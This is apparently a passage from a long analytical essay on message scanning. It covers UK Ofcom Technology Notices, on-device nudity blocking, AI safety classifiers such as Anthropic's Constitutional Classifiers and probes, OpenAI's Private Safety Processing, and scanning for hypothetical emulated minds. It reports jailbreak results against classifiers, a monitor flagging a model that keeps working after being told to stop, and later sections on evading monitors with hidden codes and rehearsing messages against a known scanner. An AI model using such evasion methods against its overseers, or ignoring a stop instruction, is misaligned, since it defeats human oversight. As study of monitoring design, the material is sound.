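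Ofcom declined to rule out any type of technology. It said accreditation would assess a product's accuracy in the abstract. It would consider the risks of using the product on an encrypted service when deciding whether to issue a notice, because it would not know the service, content and product involved until then.

This makes sense for some of the risks. A scanner that flags grooming would affect a game for teenagers differently from an app that journalists use to talk to sources. But other risks hardly depend on the service. Users can reverse-engineer any scanner that runs on their phones, and an update can change what it looks for. Ofcom could assess these risks once, at accreditation, instead of waiting until a developer has paid for an audit and a company has received a warning notice.

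Ofcom also acknowledged that a suitable product may not exist, but said it did not yet need to reach a view.

### The government's five prototypes

The government had already paid for prototypes. In November 2021, its Safety Tech Challenge Fund awarded up to £85,000 each to five projects for detecting or preventing CSAM on encrypted services. REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online privacy and harm led by the University of Bristol, then evaluated the projects.

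REPHRAIN concluded in 2023 that nobody could guarantee the confidentiality of users' messages if software monitored all of their content before encryption. Its director, Awais Rashid, said the tools would compromise privacy at large and had no built-in safeguards against repurposing them to monitor other communications.

The tools were prototypes, and further development might have made them more accurate or added safeguards. It would not have removed the confidentiality objection, which applies to any scanner that inspects every message and reports what it finds.

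Respondents to Ofcom's consultation cited REPHRAIN's evaluation as an example of how to take human rights into account. Ofcom replied that its audit closely matched REPHRAIN's criteria for performance, robustness, fairness and maintainability. The audit does not include REPHRAIN's formal human rights assessment, which considers a tool in its intended setting. Ofcom agreed that such an assessment was necessary, but again intended to make it at the notice stage. A product could therefore pass the audit even if it had the privacy problems that REPHRAIN found in the prototypes.

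### Legal objections and support

Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) argues that the first notice would fundamentally undermine end-to-end encryption in Britain and breach human rights. The campaign group expects accredited technology to be client-side scanning. In a 2022 legal opinion for the group, the barrister Matthew Ryder argued that notices would amount to state-ordered mass surveillance, with a weaker justification than the intelligence agencies need.

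The claim about the first notice goes too far, because Ofcom could send that notice to a search engine, or to a social network that can already read its users' messages, without affecting encryption. The argument is much stronger for an encrypted service. Ofcom must act compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the Strasbourg court applied in *Podchasov v. Russia*. An encrypted service that received a notice would probably cite that judgment, and Ofcom would have to explain why a scanner on every user's phone was different.

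Child-protection charities want Ofcom to use the power. In its response to the consultation, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) urged Ofcom to encourage technology that detects and blocks CSAM before people share it in an encrypted service. It asked Ofcom to keep emphasising the privacy of victims, whose pictures continue to circulate, and to give less weight to the customers a company might lose by scanning. The IWF and the NSPCC, a large British children's charity, suggested making accreditation a publicly recognised mark of quality to give developers a reason to apply.

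The IWF's proposal to block images need not involve reporting them. Section 121 allows a notice to require technology that prevents people from encountering content, so software on Ana's phone might stop a listed picture from being sent. The Act separately requires companies to report CSEA content to the NCA. It is debatable whether this duty would apply if the phone blocked the picture before it reached the service, without notifying the company.

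The NCA focused on practical matters in the parts of its consultation response that Ofcom describes, saying it wanted products that could handle high demand and adapt as offenders changed their methods. It had been more direct in April 2024, when it joined European police chiefs in calling on technology companies to keep the ability to identify and report child abuse as they introduced end-to-end encryption.

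### Blocking nude pictures on the device

On 8 June 2026, a month after Ofcom gave its advice, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave companies such as Apple and Google three months to make it impossible for children in Britain to take, share or view nude images on phones and tablets. If they did not, the government would change the law. The Home Office's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* credited Apple with introducing age checks and turning on safety features for users it had not verified as adults. But Apple's nudity detection did not cover the camera, other companies' messaging services or search.

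On 8 September, Lisa Nandy, the minister responsible for digital policy, told the House of Commons that the two companies had made progress by starting to block nude pictures on children's devices instead of blurring them. She did not think this was enough, and Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records her commitment to legislate as soon as possible. The government might drop the plan if the companies acted first, but LBC's *Children will be banned from taking and sharing nude images* quotes her as calling legislation "almost certain".

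*UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) gives the principles for the new law. Devices would block nude images in every feature, including the camera and other companies' apps. The filters would be on by default, and only adults who had proved their age could take, view or send such images. The government can't impose this through a Technology Notice, because notices apply to online services, not to a phone's camera.

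The plan is meant to prevent the creation of new images. According to the IWF, 91% of the online child sexual abuse reports it recorded in 2024 contained images or videos that children had made of themselves, in some cases because someone had groomed or deceived them. Its service for children who want such pictures removed received 19 reports involving sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. A nudity filter in the camera might stop a child from taking a new picture, which a hash list can't do.

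Biometric Update's *Device-level child safety controls to be legislated in UK as deadline expires* cites the Guardian's observation that such a block implies client-side scanning. The term fits, but this kind of scanning need not reveal a picture to anyone:

| System | What it looks for | What leaves the device after a match | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's abandoned photo matching | Known CSAM | A voucher that Apple could open once the account passed the threshold | Anyone who turned off iCloud Photos |
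| Scanner in an encrypted app under a Technology Notice | CSEA content | It depends on the product and the notice | Anyone who used another app |
| Apple's Communication Safety | Nudity | Nothing, according to Apple | Families that turn it off |
| Planned device block | Nudity | Nothing needs to | Adults who prove their age |

The government's stated principles do not mention reporting. If the filter works entirely on the phone, a child who tried to take a nude picture would know that the phone had blocked it, but Apple, Google and the police would not learn of the attempt.

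Adults would also have to give up some privacy. They would have to prove their age to turn off the filter, and depending on the method, the company that checks it might learn who they are. Those who refused would keep the filter, so the scanning would affect many adults as well as children. The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids’ devices* (2026) reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch called protecting children a "noble goal" but criticised what it described as digital ID checks and surveillance software.

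A mistaken block would be far less serious than a mistaken report, but it could still do harm. For example, a phone might block a photo of a rash that a 15-year-old needed to take for a doctor, and under the stated principles a parent could not approve the picture on the child's phone.

The block would also scan more of the device than Apple's photo matching would have. Apple planned to check only photographs being uploaded to iCloud, while the block would have to examine what the camera captures and what other apps display. As with other scanners, an update could widen the search or add reporting. Parliament could prohibit reporting in the new law, which would at least prevent a company from adding it without a public decision.

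Even a perfect filter would do little to stop adults from trading known images, since they could prove their age and turn it off. The government would still have to decide whether to use section 121 to look for those images in encrypted messages.

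## Scanning what goes into and comes out of today's AI models

AI companies usually don't need client-side scanning, because they can already read what people send to their chatbots. If Ana types a question into ChatGPT, the chatbot is the recipient, so its maker, OpenAI, holds the key that decrypts her question. OpenAI can inspect both the question and the answer on its own servers, much as messaging companies searched photographs before end-to-end encryption.

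In October 2025, OpenAI said it uses classifiers to assess text, images and audio in real time. To find CSAM, it also uses a classifier made by Thorn and blocklists from groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Human reviewers read flagged activity with the surrounding conversation because, OpenAI says, automated systems may not fully capture intent. Google's reviewers had less context when they judged the San Francisco father's medical photographs.

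### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an unusually detailed account of one such system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to stop "universal jailbreaks" in the field of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that reliably gets it to answer most forbidden questions in a field.

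The system relies on classifiers because no list of forbidden sentences would be long enough. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what is and isn't allowed. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model then writes examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers, software translates and rewords them for variety, and the classifiers learn from the results. The law makes it much harder for developers of CSAM classifiers to create training examples this way.

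Anthropic can forbid something new by editing the rules and generating new examples. Sharma and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, and it is one for a company facing new dangers, but critics of scanners on phones worry about the same flexibility.

### When the answer stops

The 2025 system used two classifiers, both of them language models:

1. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and can block it.
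2. If the prompt passes, Claude starts to answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful.
4. If the estimate exceeds a cut-off, the system stops the answer and the user does not see the rest.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the estimates after four successive words are 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.62. The answer stops at the fourth word. Unlike a hash scanner, which checks a finished picture, this classifier has to predict whether an unfinished text will become harmful. It therefore trains on the beginnings of many texts, each labelled by whether the whole text was harmful.

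The rest of the software also has to act on the classifier's result. In one test, the classifier correctly flagged the answers produced by what seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but a fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag.

### What the 2025 tests measured

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and it is easy to mix up the results.

The first was a prototype, which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

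The second version was meant to be practical. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not used in training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the first version, so the results don't show that one system both resisted those attacks and added so few refusals.

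### A cheaper first check

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's successor, which checks everything cheaply and only suspicious exchanges thoroughly.

The first check uses Claude's activations, the long lists of internal numbers it produces for every token. A small program called a linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. NeuralHash uses the same kind of sum to find which side of a hyperplane a picture falls on. The system averages the scores over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger the check.

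The probe adds very little computation because Claude has already done most of what it needs. For an open model with 27 billion adjustable numbers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion adjustable numbers would need about 8 billion operations per token.

If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the question and the answer together. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose the probe gives 2, the classifier gives −3 and the cut-off is 0. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is below the cut-off, so the answer continues.

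Anthropic tried this on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Some of those refusals were presumably right, so 0.05% is not the false positive rate. But if dangerous requests are very rare, most of the refusals were probably mistakes, as in a search for rare pictures. When a refusal is mistaken, the user loses only an answer.

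Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
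| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A weakness counted as serious if someone could use it to get answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

The clearest gain is the lower cost. The 3.5% figure is a share of the older classifiers' cost, not of Claude's. If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two designs guarded different models.

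The refusal rate improved less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% when they set it up themselves. Two designs in the table had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The evidence for greater robustness is suggestive but thin. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered about four serious weaknesses, but the testers found one. If the rate had not changed, a result at least that good would still occur about 12% of the time. Nobody in the paid testing found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Outside that programme, however, experts found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools. Theoretical work also finds limits to what a filter can catch if it is weaker than the system it filters.

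The probe reads what happens inside the model, so it is not really a scanner of inputs and outputs. Anthropic can use one because it runs Claude. Someone who could see only the questions and answers would have to rely on the separate classifier. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, that classifier alone let through substantially more than the classifier and probe did together.

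### Processing that the operator cannot read

Some newer services, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute, try to keep the company that runs the model from reading requests. These services handle AI tasks that phones send to the cloud. They use secure enclaves, protected parts of a computer that the operator is not supposed to be able to read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that such hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

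Google's service, for example, uses hardware from the chipmaker AMD that divides a server's memory into encrypted segments, which the server's own operating system can't decrypt, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). On its own AI chips, Google allows only approved software to run and rules out administrative access. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google promises to keep requests and results only as long as it needs them to answer, and that relays run by other companies hide users' internet addresses.

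Ana can't see inside the data centre, so her phone needs some evidence that it is talking to a real enclave. The hardware provides this through attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. In outline, attestation works like this:

1. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. Ana's phone, or software acting for it, checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version.
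4. If they match, the phone sends her request in a form that only the enclave can decrypt.

An ordinary hash is ideal here, although it fails for photographs, because even a tiny change to the software should be obvious.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is trustworthy, so somebody still has to read the program. The root hash of Apple's list had the same limit. Confer, a chatbot from Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, makes its program easier to inspect. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews, all of Confer's software is open source, and users can verify that the published version is the one in use. Confer encrypts stored conversations with a key that stays on the user's device.

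Users also have to trust whoever makes the hardware and controls the system. A security assessment of Google's service, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), found good protection from malicious insiders but noted that the system relies on proprietary hardware and central control. It also found that user data would not be exposed to outsiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

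Ana can't tell from these protections whether Apple, Meta or Google checks her requests for abuse. Even with encrypted memory and valid attestation, an enclave could run a classifier beside the model and send out nothing, a single warning or the whole conversation. To find out, she would need to know what the approved software does and what it may send out.

One advantage of running such a check in an enclave rather than on a phone is that users would not have a copy of the classifier to take apart, as they did with NeuralHash. A probe could also run in the enclave, because the model's activations would be in the same protected memory. But attestation would not rule out a hidden second purpose, since a signed hash can prove only that the classifier has not changed since an auditor approved it.

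### OpenAI's plan for encrypted chats

OpenAI has proposed something close to this for ChatGPT. In August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company was very serious about adding encryption but had no timeline. According to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025), encryption would probably start with temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history. In a statement on teenagers' safety, OpenAI said it was developing ways to keep conversations private even from its own employees, with exceptions for the most serious risks.

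The plan became more specific in November 2025, when The New York Times was demanding 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a lawsuit. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, responded publicly, and Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the proposal. OpenAI would encrypt messages on users' devices so that nobody else could read them, "even OpenAI". Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or cybersecurity threats, might go to a small, vetted team.

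Taken literally, these promises conflict, because if OpenAI can't read a chat, neither can its reviewers. A reviewer could see a serious case only if Ana's phone or some other trusted system flagged the chat and then released it. The privacy promise could then hold in full only for unflagged chats. Apple's photo matching made a similar exception, but only for accounts with about 30 matches to a list of known images. No such list exists for threats to life, so a classifier would have to distinguish a plan from a joke, a scene in a novel or a frightened person's account of someone else's threat.

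The model also has to read Ana's message to answer it, so encrypting it on her phone is not enough to keep it private. OpenAI would need an enclave or something similar on its servers. The safety check could run there or on her phone. Running it on her phone would be client-side scanning in the strict sense.

A year later, OpenAI had apparently not launched client-side encryption for ChatGPT. In October 2026, it introduced locked chats, which hide chosen conversations behind a PIN. The PIN protects Ana's locked chats from someone who borrows her phone. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN*, these chats are not end-to-end encrypted, and locking a chat doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it.

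### Automated checks for business customers

Some organisations that connect their own software to OpenAI's models have an agreement called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI can still check each exchange separately, but this can miss misuse that is visible only across many exchanges. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system to look for such patterns, called Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*.

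The content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems examine related exchanges together. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert but not what anyone wrote, while the customer gets the full alert. The system can look for dangerous behaviour by the AI as well as by its users. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that keeps working on a task after someone tells it to stop.

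"Zero retention" here means that OpenAI's staff have no readable copy of the exchanges. Somebody still has to keep them for comparison, so an employee who uses the model at work may gain privacy from OpenAI but not from her employer.

By late November, OpenAI listed the system in its documentation among several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who keeps the content | What OpenAI's staff may see |
|---|---|---|
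| Default | OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | Prompts and answers in the logs |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The category and severity of an alert |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | No content, unless the law requires human review |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | The flagged content |

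OpenAI has publicly promised to keep offering Zero Data Retention, but it reserves the right to withdraw the option from particular customers for particular models, with advance written notice. It can impose Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic later planned to let companies with zero-retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

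Keeping staff from seeing the content also rules out human review, the usual remedy for false alarms. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI may have to decide whether to act against a customer based on the alert alone. The customer can investigate and appeal, but may have to hand over the private content to show that the alert was wrong. When OpenAI announced the system, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given few details about false alarms.

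In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk on combining enclaves and attestation with safety checks, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali named appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because each one changes the hash that attestation reports, so outsiders have to inspect the software again or trust the company.

OpenAI scans every image that customers submit to its models for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), rather than relying on a limited signal. If a classifier detects possible CSAM, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even under Zero Data Retention or Private Safety Processing. OpenAI points out that American law requires it to report apparent CSAM, but the law doesn't require it to search for such material, so the scanning is OpenAI's choice. A photograph that a parent takes of a child for medical reasons could also be held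 for review, whatever the customer's contract says about retention.

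## Whether the scheme would work for an encrypted digital mind

Suppose Ana is now an emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of her brain closely enough to think and remember as she did. Nobody can build such a program yet. She no longer has a body or a phone, and she runs in a hosting company's data centre. The company can't read her memories or thoughts. It only carries messages to and from her, and a scanner checks those messages for forbidden content.

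None of the works consulted on digital minds and mental privacy discusses this exact proposal. Some describe how to seal a mind off from its host, and others describe how to monitor minds without learning more than necessary. The two scanning designs compared below and the judgments about how well they would work are the author's inferences from those works and from experience with scanning on phones.

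### A home that its host can't open

In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worried that anyone who obtained a digital person's code could run huge numbers of copies in horrible conditions. To prevent this, he proposed a sealed virtual home that the person would control. The person would decide what their surroundings looked like, whether to listen to visitors and how those visitors appeared. They could also pause themselves for as long as they liked, store private files and hold encrypted conversations.

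Christiano would protect the home by applying indistinguishability obfuscation to Ana and the home together. This technique rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. The formal guarantee is that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can practically tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

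Ana's life would then proceed in small steps:

1. The company supplies Ana's last saved state, which it can't read, and any new message for her.
2. The obfuscated program, which has a secret key hidden inside it, checks that the saved state carries its own signature.
3. The program decrypts the state and runs Ana and her home for one step.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state, then returns it to the company with anything Ana wants to send.

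The company can't change Ana's memories, because an altered state would fail the signature check. But it can refuse to run her, run several copies of her, or restart her from an older state.

Christiano considered this last power a serious weakness. An attacker could save Ana's state and try a billion different messages on her until one got the response he wanted. He might even persuade her to hand over her own code.

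To prevent this, Christiano would add a small tamper-resistant device that signs each incoming message with a number and never uses the same number twice. The program would accept a message only if it had the next number in the sequence. If the device had reached 500 and the company restored Ana's state from step 400, the company could only replay messages she had already received.

Christiano also described a version with simpler hardware. Each device holds two secrets and will reveal only one of them. The program turns each new message into a string of 100 bits, one for each of 100 devices, and each bit determines whether the company must reveal that device's first or second secret. A different message would produce a different string, so the company would need secrets that the devices will no longer reveal. A third version would use quantum computers to avoid relying on a trusted manufacturer.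 Christiano gave this version at least an 85% chance of working, though it needed some new ideas.

The main obstacle is speed. Christiano thought obfuscation would slow a program by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. At ten billion, one second of Ana's life would take more than 300 years to run. He hoped to obfuscate only a small controller and run most of the computation with homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it and might eventually be only 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing. With further reductions in overhead, he would not have been surprised by a total slowdown of a factor of 2, but he also found 10 or 10,000 plausible. The secure enclaves that some cloud AI services already use would slow Ana far less, but she would have to trust the company that made the chips.

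### Monitors that report and forget

Christiano did not discuss scanning. The closest proposals come from people who wanted to inspect digital minds or human data without revealing everything to the inspector's employer.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered how two states that distrust each other, each with a population of emulations, might enforce a treaty. Teams of monitors, also emulations, would work inside an open-source program that protected the resident minds from tampering. The monitors could send out only short, public messages, to prevent them from using codes. They would also regularly revert to an earlier backup, forgetting what they had learned. A state could then admit them without fearing that they would pass its secrets to an enemy.

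In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) apply a similar idea to private computers. A digital inspector would have full access to the computer, report whether it had found criminal activity and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone concerned could verify how it worked.

*Tour Of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) describes a system for searching human data. Companies would keep their users' data, and a government agency would supply a classifier. A cryptographic method called secure multiparty computation would run the classifier on the data without the agency seeing the data. The agency would learn only which people were suspicious enough, and would need a judge's approval to learn more. An auditor would check that the false positive rate stayed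 below a legal maximum. Garfinkel considered the system infeasible at the time, because the method required too much computation and classifiers were not accurate enough for most crimes, especially rare ones.

He compared such a search to a bomb-sniffing dog, which detects explosives but doesn't reveal what else is in a bag. The US Supreme Court has held that using such a dog is not a search if it reveals only unlawful activity, is accurate enough and does not trespass. A scanner that the law forces into a mind's own home would probably be trespassing.

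### A scanner inside or a gateway outside

The first design is client-side scanning with the scanner inside Ana's sealed environment instead of on a phone. When she writes to Ben, she places the message in an outbox. The scanner reads it there and releases only a result, "clear" or "flagged". The environment then encrypts the message for Ben.

The second design puts a gateway outside the encrypted mind. Ana's thoughts stay encrypted, but she has to send her messages in a form the gateway can read. The gateway's operator, perhaps the hosting company or a public agency, has the same access to her messages that a messaging company had before end-to-end encryption.

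| | Scanner inside | Gateway outside |
|---|---|---|
| Key to Ana's thoughts | Hidden in the obfuscated program, or in the chip if she runs in an enclave | The same |
| Keys to her messages | Ana's home and Ben | The gateway's operator |
| Who learns of a hit | Whoever receives the verdict, without the message | The operator, with the message |
| What Ana can verify | Which program is scanning her, and how it works if the code is public | With Ben's help, whether her messages arrived unchanged |
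| Who can correct a mistake | Nobody outside, unless somebody releases the message | The operator's reviewers |

The company couldn't add a scanner to a home that was already sealed, so it would have to refuse to run any home without one. The builder would have to prove that the scanner was there. For a home in an enclave, attestation could provide that proof. For an obfuscated home, the builder might use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Garfinkel suggests using such proofs to show the public that an agency is running an approved algorithm while keeping the algorithm's details secret.

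The inner scanner should be able to read only the outbox. If it could also reach Ana's memory, a single update might let it read her thoughts instead of just checking her letters. Ana could check the code for such access before she moved in, but that would give her little protection if someone else could later sign updates that her home had to accept.

Even a verdict can leak secrets if the scanner is rigged. Suppose Ana sends 10,000 messages a day and the scanner flags one of them. Which message it flags can carry about 13 bits of information, since 2^13 is about 8,000. Twenty days of flags could therefore reveal a 256-bit encryption key. A single verdict for the whole day could carry only one bit, so the same leak would take at least 256 days, but a daily verdict would come too late to stop a harmful message.

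As an emulation, Ana would also do all her checking in an environment that someone else might have built, and a rigged home could show her a valid signature where there was none. She couldn't borrow another home and compare the results, as she could if she doubted her phone. She would need trustworthy people, or other minds, to have examined the home before anyone sealed her in it. With a gateway, she couldn't rule out that the operator kept copies of everything.

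### Old items, new ideas

A hash list would work about as well for a digital mind as it does for a phone. It could find known abuse images or known malicious software in Ana's messages. It would probably not find a stolen copy of another mind, though Bostrom and Shulman point out that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. A mind changes as it runs, so an ordinary hash of its saved state would no longer match after its next thought. Finding stolen copies would require a perceptual hash for minds, which somebody would have to invent.

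A scanner that only checks content against a list of known material would miss a newly invented weapon or fraud, and much of the worry about powerful digital minds is about new ideas like these. The scanner would therefore need a classifier, which would have to judge text, pictures, software and perhaps forms of communication that people don't use.

### Ten thousand false flags a day

Suppose a million minds each exchange 10,000 messages a day, and the scanner flags one innocent message in a million. That is an excellent rate for a classifier, but across 10 billion messages it produces 10,000 false flags a day, or an average of one per mind every 100 days. If the errors were independent, about 97% of innocent minds would be falsely flagged at least once within a year.

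If one message in ten million were harmful and the scanner found 90% of those, it would make 900 correct flags a day, and only about 8% of all flags would be right. At five minutes per flag, just over 100 people working eight-hour days could check them all, but they would have to read the messages, which the inner scanner is meant to prevent. A system designed to release only verdicts would have to either act on flags that were mostly wrong or let reviewers see the flagged messages.

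A second, slower program inside the sealed environment could recheck each flag and then erase its copy of the message, much like Bostrom and Shulman's inspector. This would help if the two programs made different mistakes. A match threshold like Apple's would also remove most chance errors, but it is better suited to catching people who collect hundreds of images than to catching a mind that could do great harm with one message.

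Errors would be worse for digital minds because such minds could be copied and could run faster than humans. If the classifier wrongly classified one of Ana's habitual phrases, it would make the same error with every copy of her. If Ana ran 100 times faster than a human and wrote 100 times as many messages, she would get a false flag every day, and a five-minute review would feel to her like more than eight hours.

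### A speaker who can rehearse

Ana could evade a classifier by rephrasing her instructions, spreading them over fifty messages, disguising them as a story or using a code she and Ben had agreed on. She could also hide a message inside an innocent letter. If the letter had 20 places where two words would do equally well, her choices could carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million prearranged messages. If she wrote 10,000 such letters a day, they could carry 25,000 bytes, or a few thousand words of hidden text. A classifier that judged only the meaning of each letter would not detect it.

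Shulman's limit on message length would help against such codes, but he proposed it for monitors with little to report, and it would make an ordinary conversation with Ben impossible. The scanner could more easily reject anything that looked like encrypted data, which Ana could otherwise produce on the computers in her home, but a hidden message of this kind doesn't look encrypted.

If the inner scanner's code is public, Ana can run a copy at home and rewrite a message until it passes, as researchers did with NeuralHash. If part of the code is secret, she can't verify what the scanner looks for. The gateway avoids this problem because its operator can keep the classifier away from her and count her failed attempts, but the operator has to read her messages to do so. I don't see a design that gives Ana full knowledge of the scanner without also helping her defeat it.

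A host that could rewind Ana could also frame her by trying different messages on her until she wrote something forbidden, then keeping only that version of events. The flag would be correct, and the signatures would show that Ana had written the message. Christiano's numbering device should prevent this, so any system that punished minds for what they wrote would need something like it.

### Where scanning is easier than on a phone

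In some ways, a sealed mind is easier to scan than a phone. Ana can't uninstall the scanner if the home won't run without it. Everything she sends has to go through the same exit, whereas a person whose phone is scanned can still whisper to a friend or post a letter. A single attested program could serve all the minds in a data centre, so experts would inspect one program instead of a different one for every app and phone.

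The results would also be easier to check. If the home kept a sealed record of flagged messages, an appeal body could rerun the same version of the scanner on them and compare the results. This would expose a host that had invented a hit, but it would not reveal mistakes that the classifier made every time.

But each of these advantages takes something away from Ana. Unlike a phone's owner, she can't switch to another app or device, and she can't speak except through the exit. She could move only if a host with different rules existed and her current host let her leave.

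### Who decides what a mind may hear

An incoming filter would affect Ana far more than a scanner on a phone affects its owner. If a phone blocks an article, its owner can buy the newspaper or ask a neighbour about it, but everything Ana learns about the outside world comes in as data through the boundary. Whoever controls the list of forbidden inputs can prevent her from learning about a war, an election, or the list itself.

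Christiano's design gives this control to Ana, who decides whom to hear and can retreat to her home from any virtual world that someone else runs. A compulsory filter would take away part of that control. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on devices meant to improve human thinking, distinguishes exposing someone's thoughts, which threatens mental privacy, from interfering with them, which threatens cognitive liberty. It defines cognitive liberty as freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes. A scanner that reads Ana's outgoing letters raises a question of privacy, while a filter on everything she perceives is closer to interference, even though it does not act on her thinking.

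There are good reasons to filter some inputs. Christiano warns that an attacker could send trillions of malicious inputs to find one that breaks the home's software, and that enough persuasion might get Ana to give up her own code. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people who deal with extremely persuasive AI systems might need "guardian AIs" to protect them. They also note that someone could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the results on the other copies.

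Whether Ana chooses the guardian matters a great deal. A filter she chose could warn her about an input and let her decide whether to open it. If the law required a filter, it could still require the filter to tell her about every block. Senders could help by numbering and signing their messages, so that Ana would notice a gap. But if the filter blocked someone from the start, she would never know that the person had written.

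### Harm that produces no message

A boundary scanner can find only what crosses the boundary. It could still be useful against most crimes that target people outside, because Ana can't defraud or threaten Ben without sending something to somebody. But some serious harms could take place entirely inside the encrypted computation.

Bostrom and Shulman give the main example, which they call "mind crime". A sufficiently capable AI might create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them. Nobody suffers when a human novelist imagines a character in pain, but a digital mind might imagine the character in enough detail to make it conscious, and the character would then be a victim. The scanner would miss this abuse because it would correctly find that no forbidden message had left the mind.

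The mind in the home may also be the victim. Someone could seal a stolen copy of Ana in a home with a program that torments her, and give that program control of the outbox. Christiano's construction would keep the hosting company from reading or altering what is inside, just as it would for any other home. Bostrom and Shulman note that people could secretly create, imprison and mistreat digital minds inside a computer, and argue that something like child protection services may be needed. They also acknowledge that cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

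The host would still have some metadata, such as how much computing power and memory the home used. If a home registered for one mind used enough for a thousand, the host would have reason to ask why. But this is a weak test. Christiano expected that a home could use terabytes of memory before it added much to the cost of running its owner, so heavy use may be innocent. A strict limit wouldn't solve the problem either, because computing power affects how fast a mind runs more than whether it can run at all. If a home had spare power equal to a tenth of what Ana uses, it could run a second mind like hers at a tenth of her speed.

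The owner also can't easily prove that nothing bad is happening. Garfinkel observes that in arms control, proving that something prohibited doesn't exist anywhere in a country is much harder than proving that something does exist. The same is true of a large encrypted computation. The owner could in principle prove that an approved classifier had examined all of it and found nothing, but nobody knows how to build a classifier that can recognise suffering in unfamiliar software.

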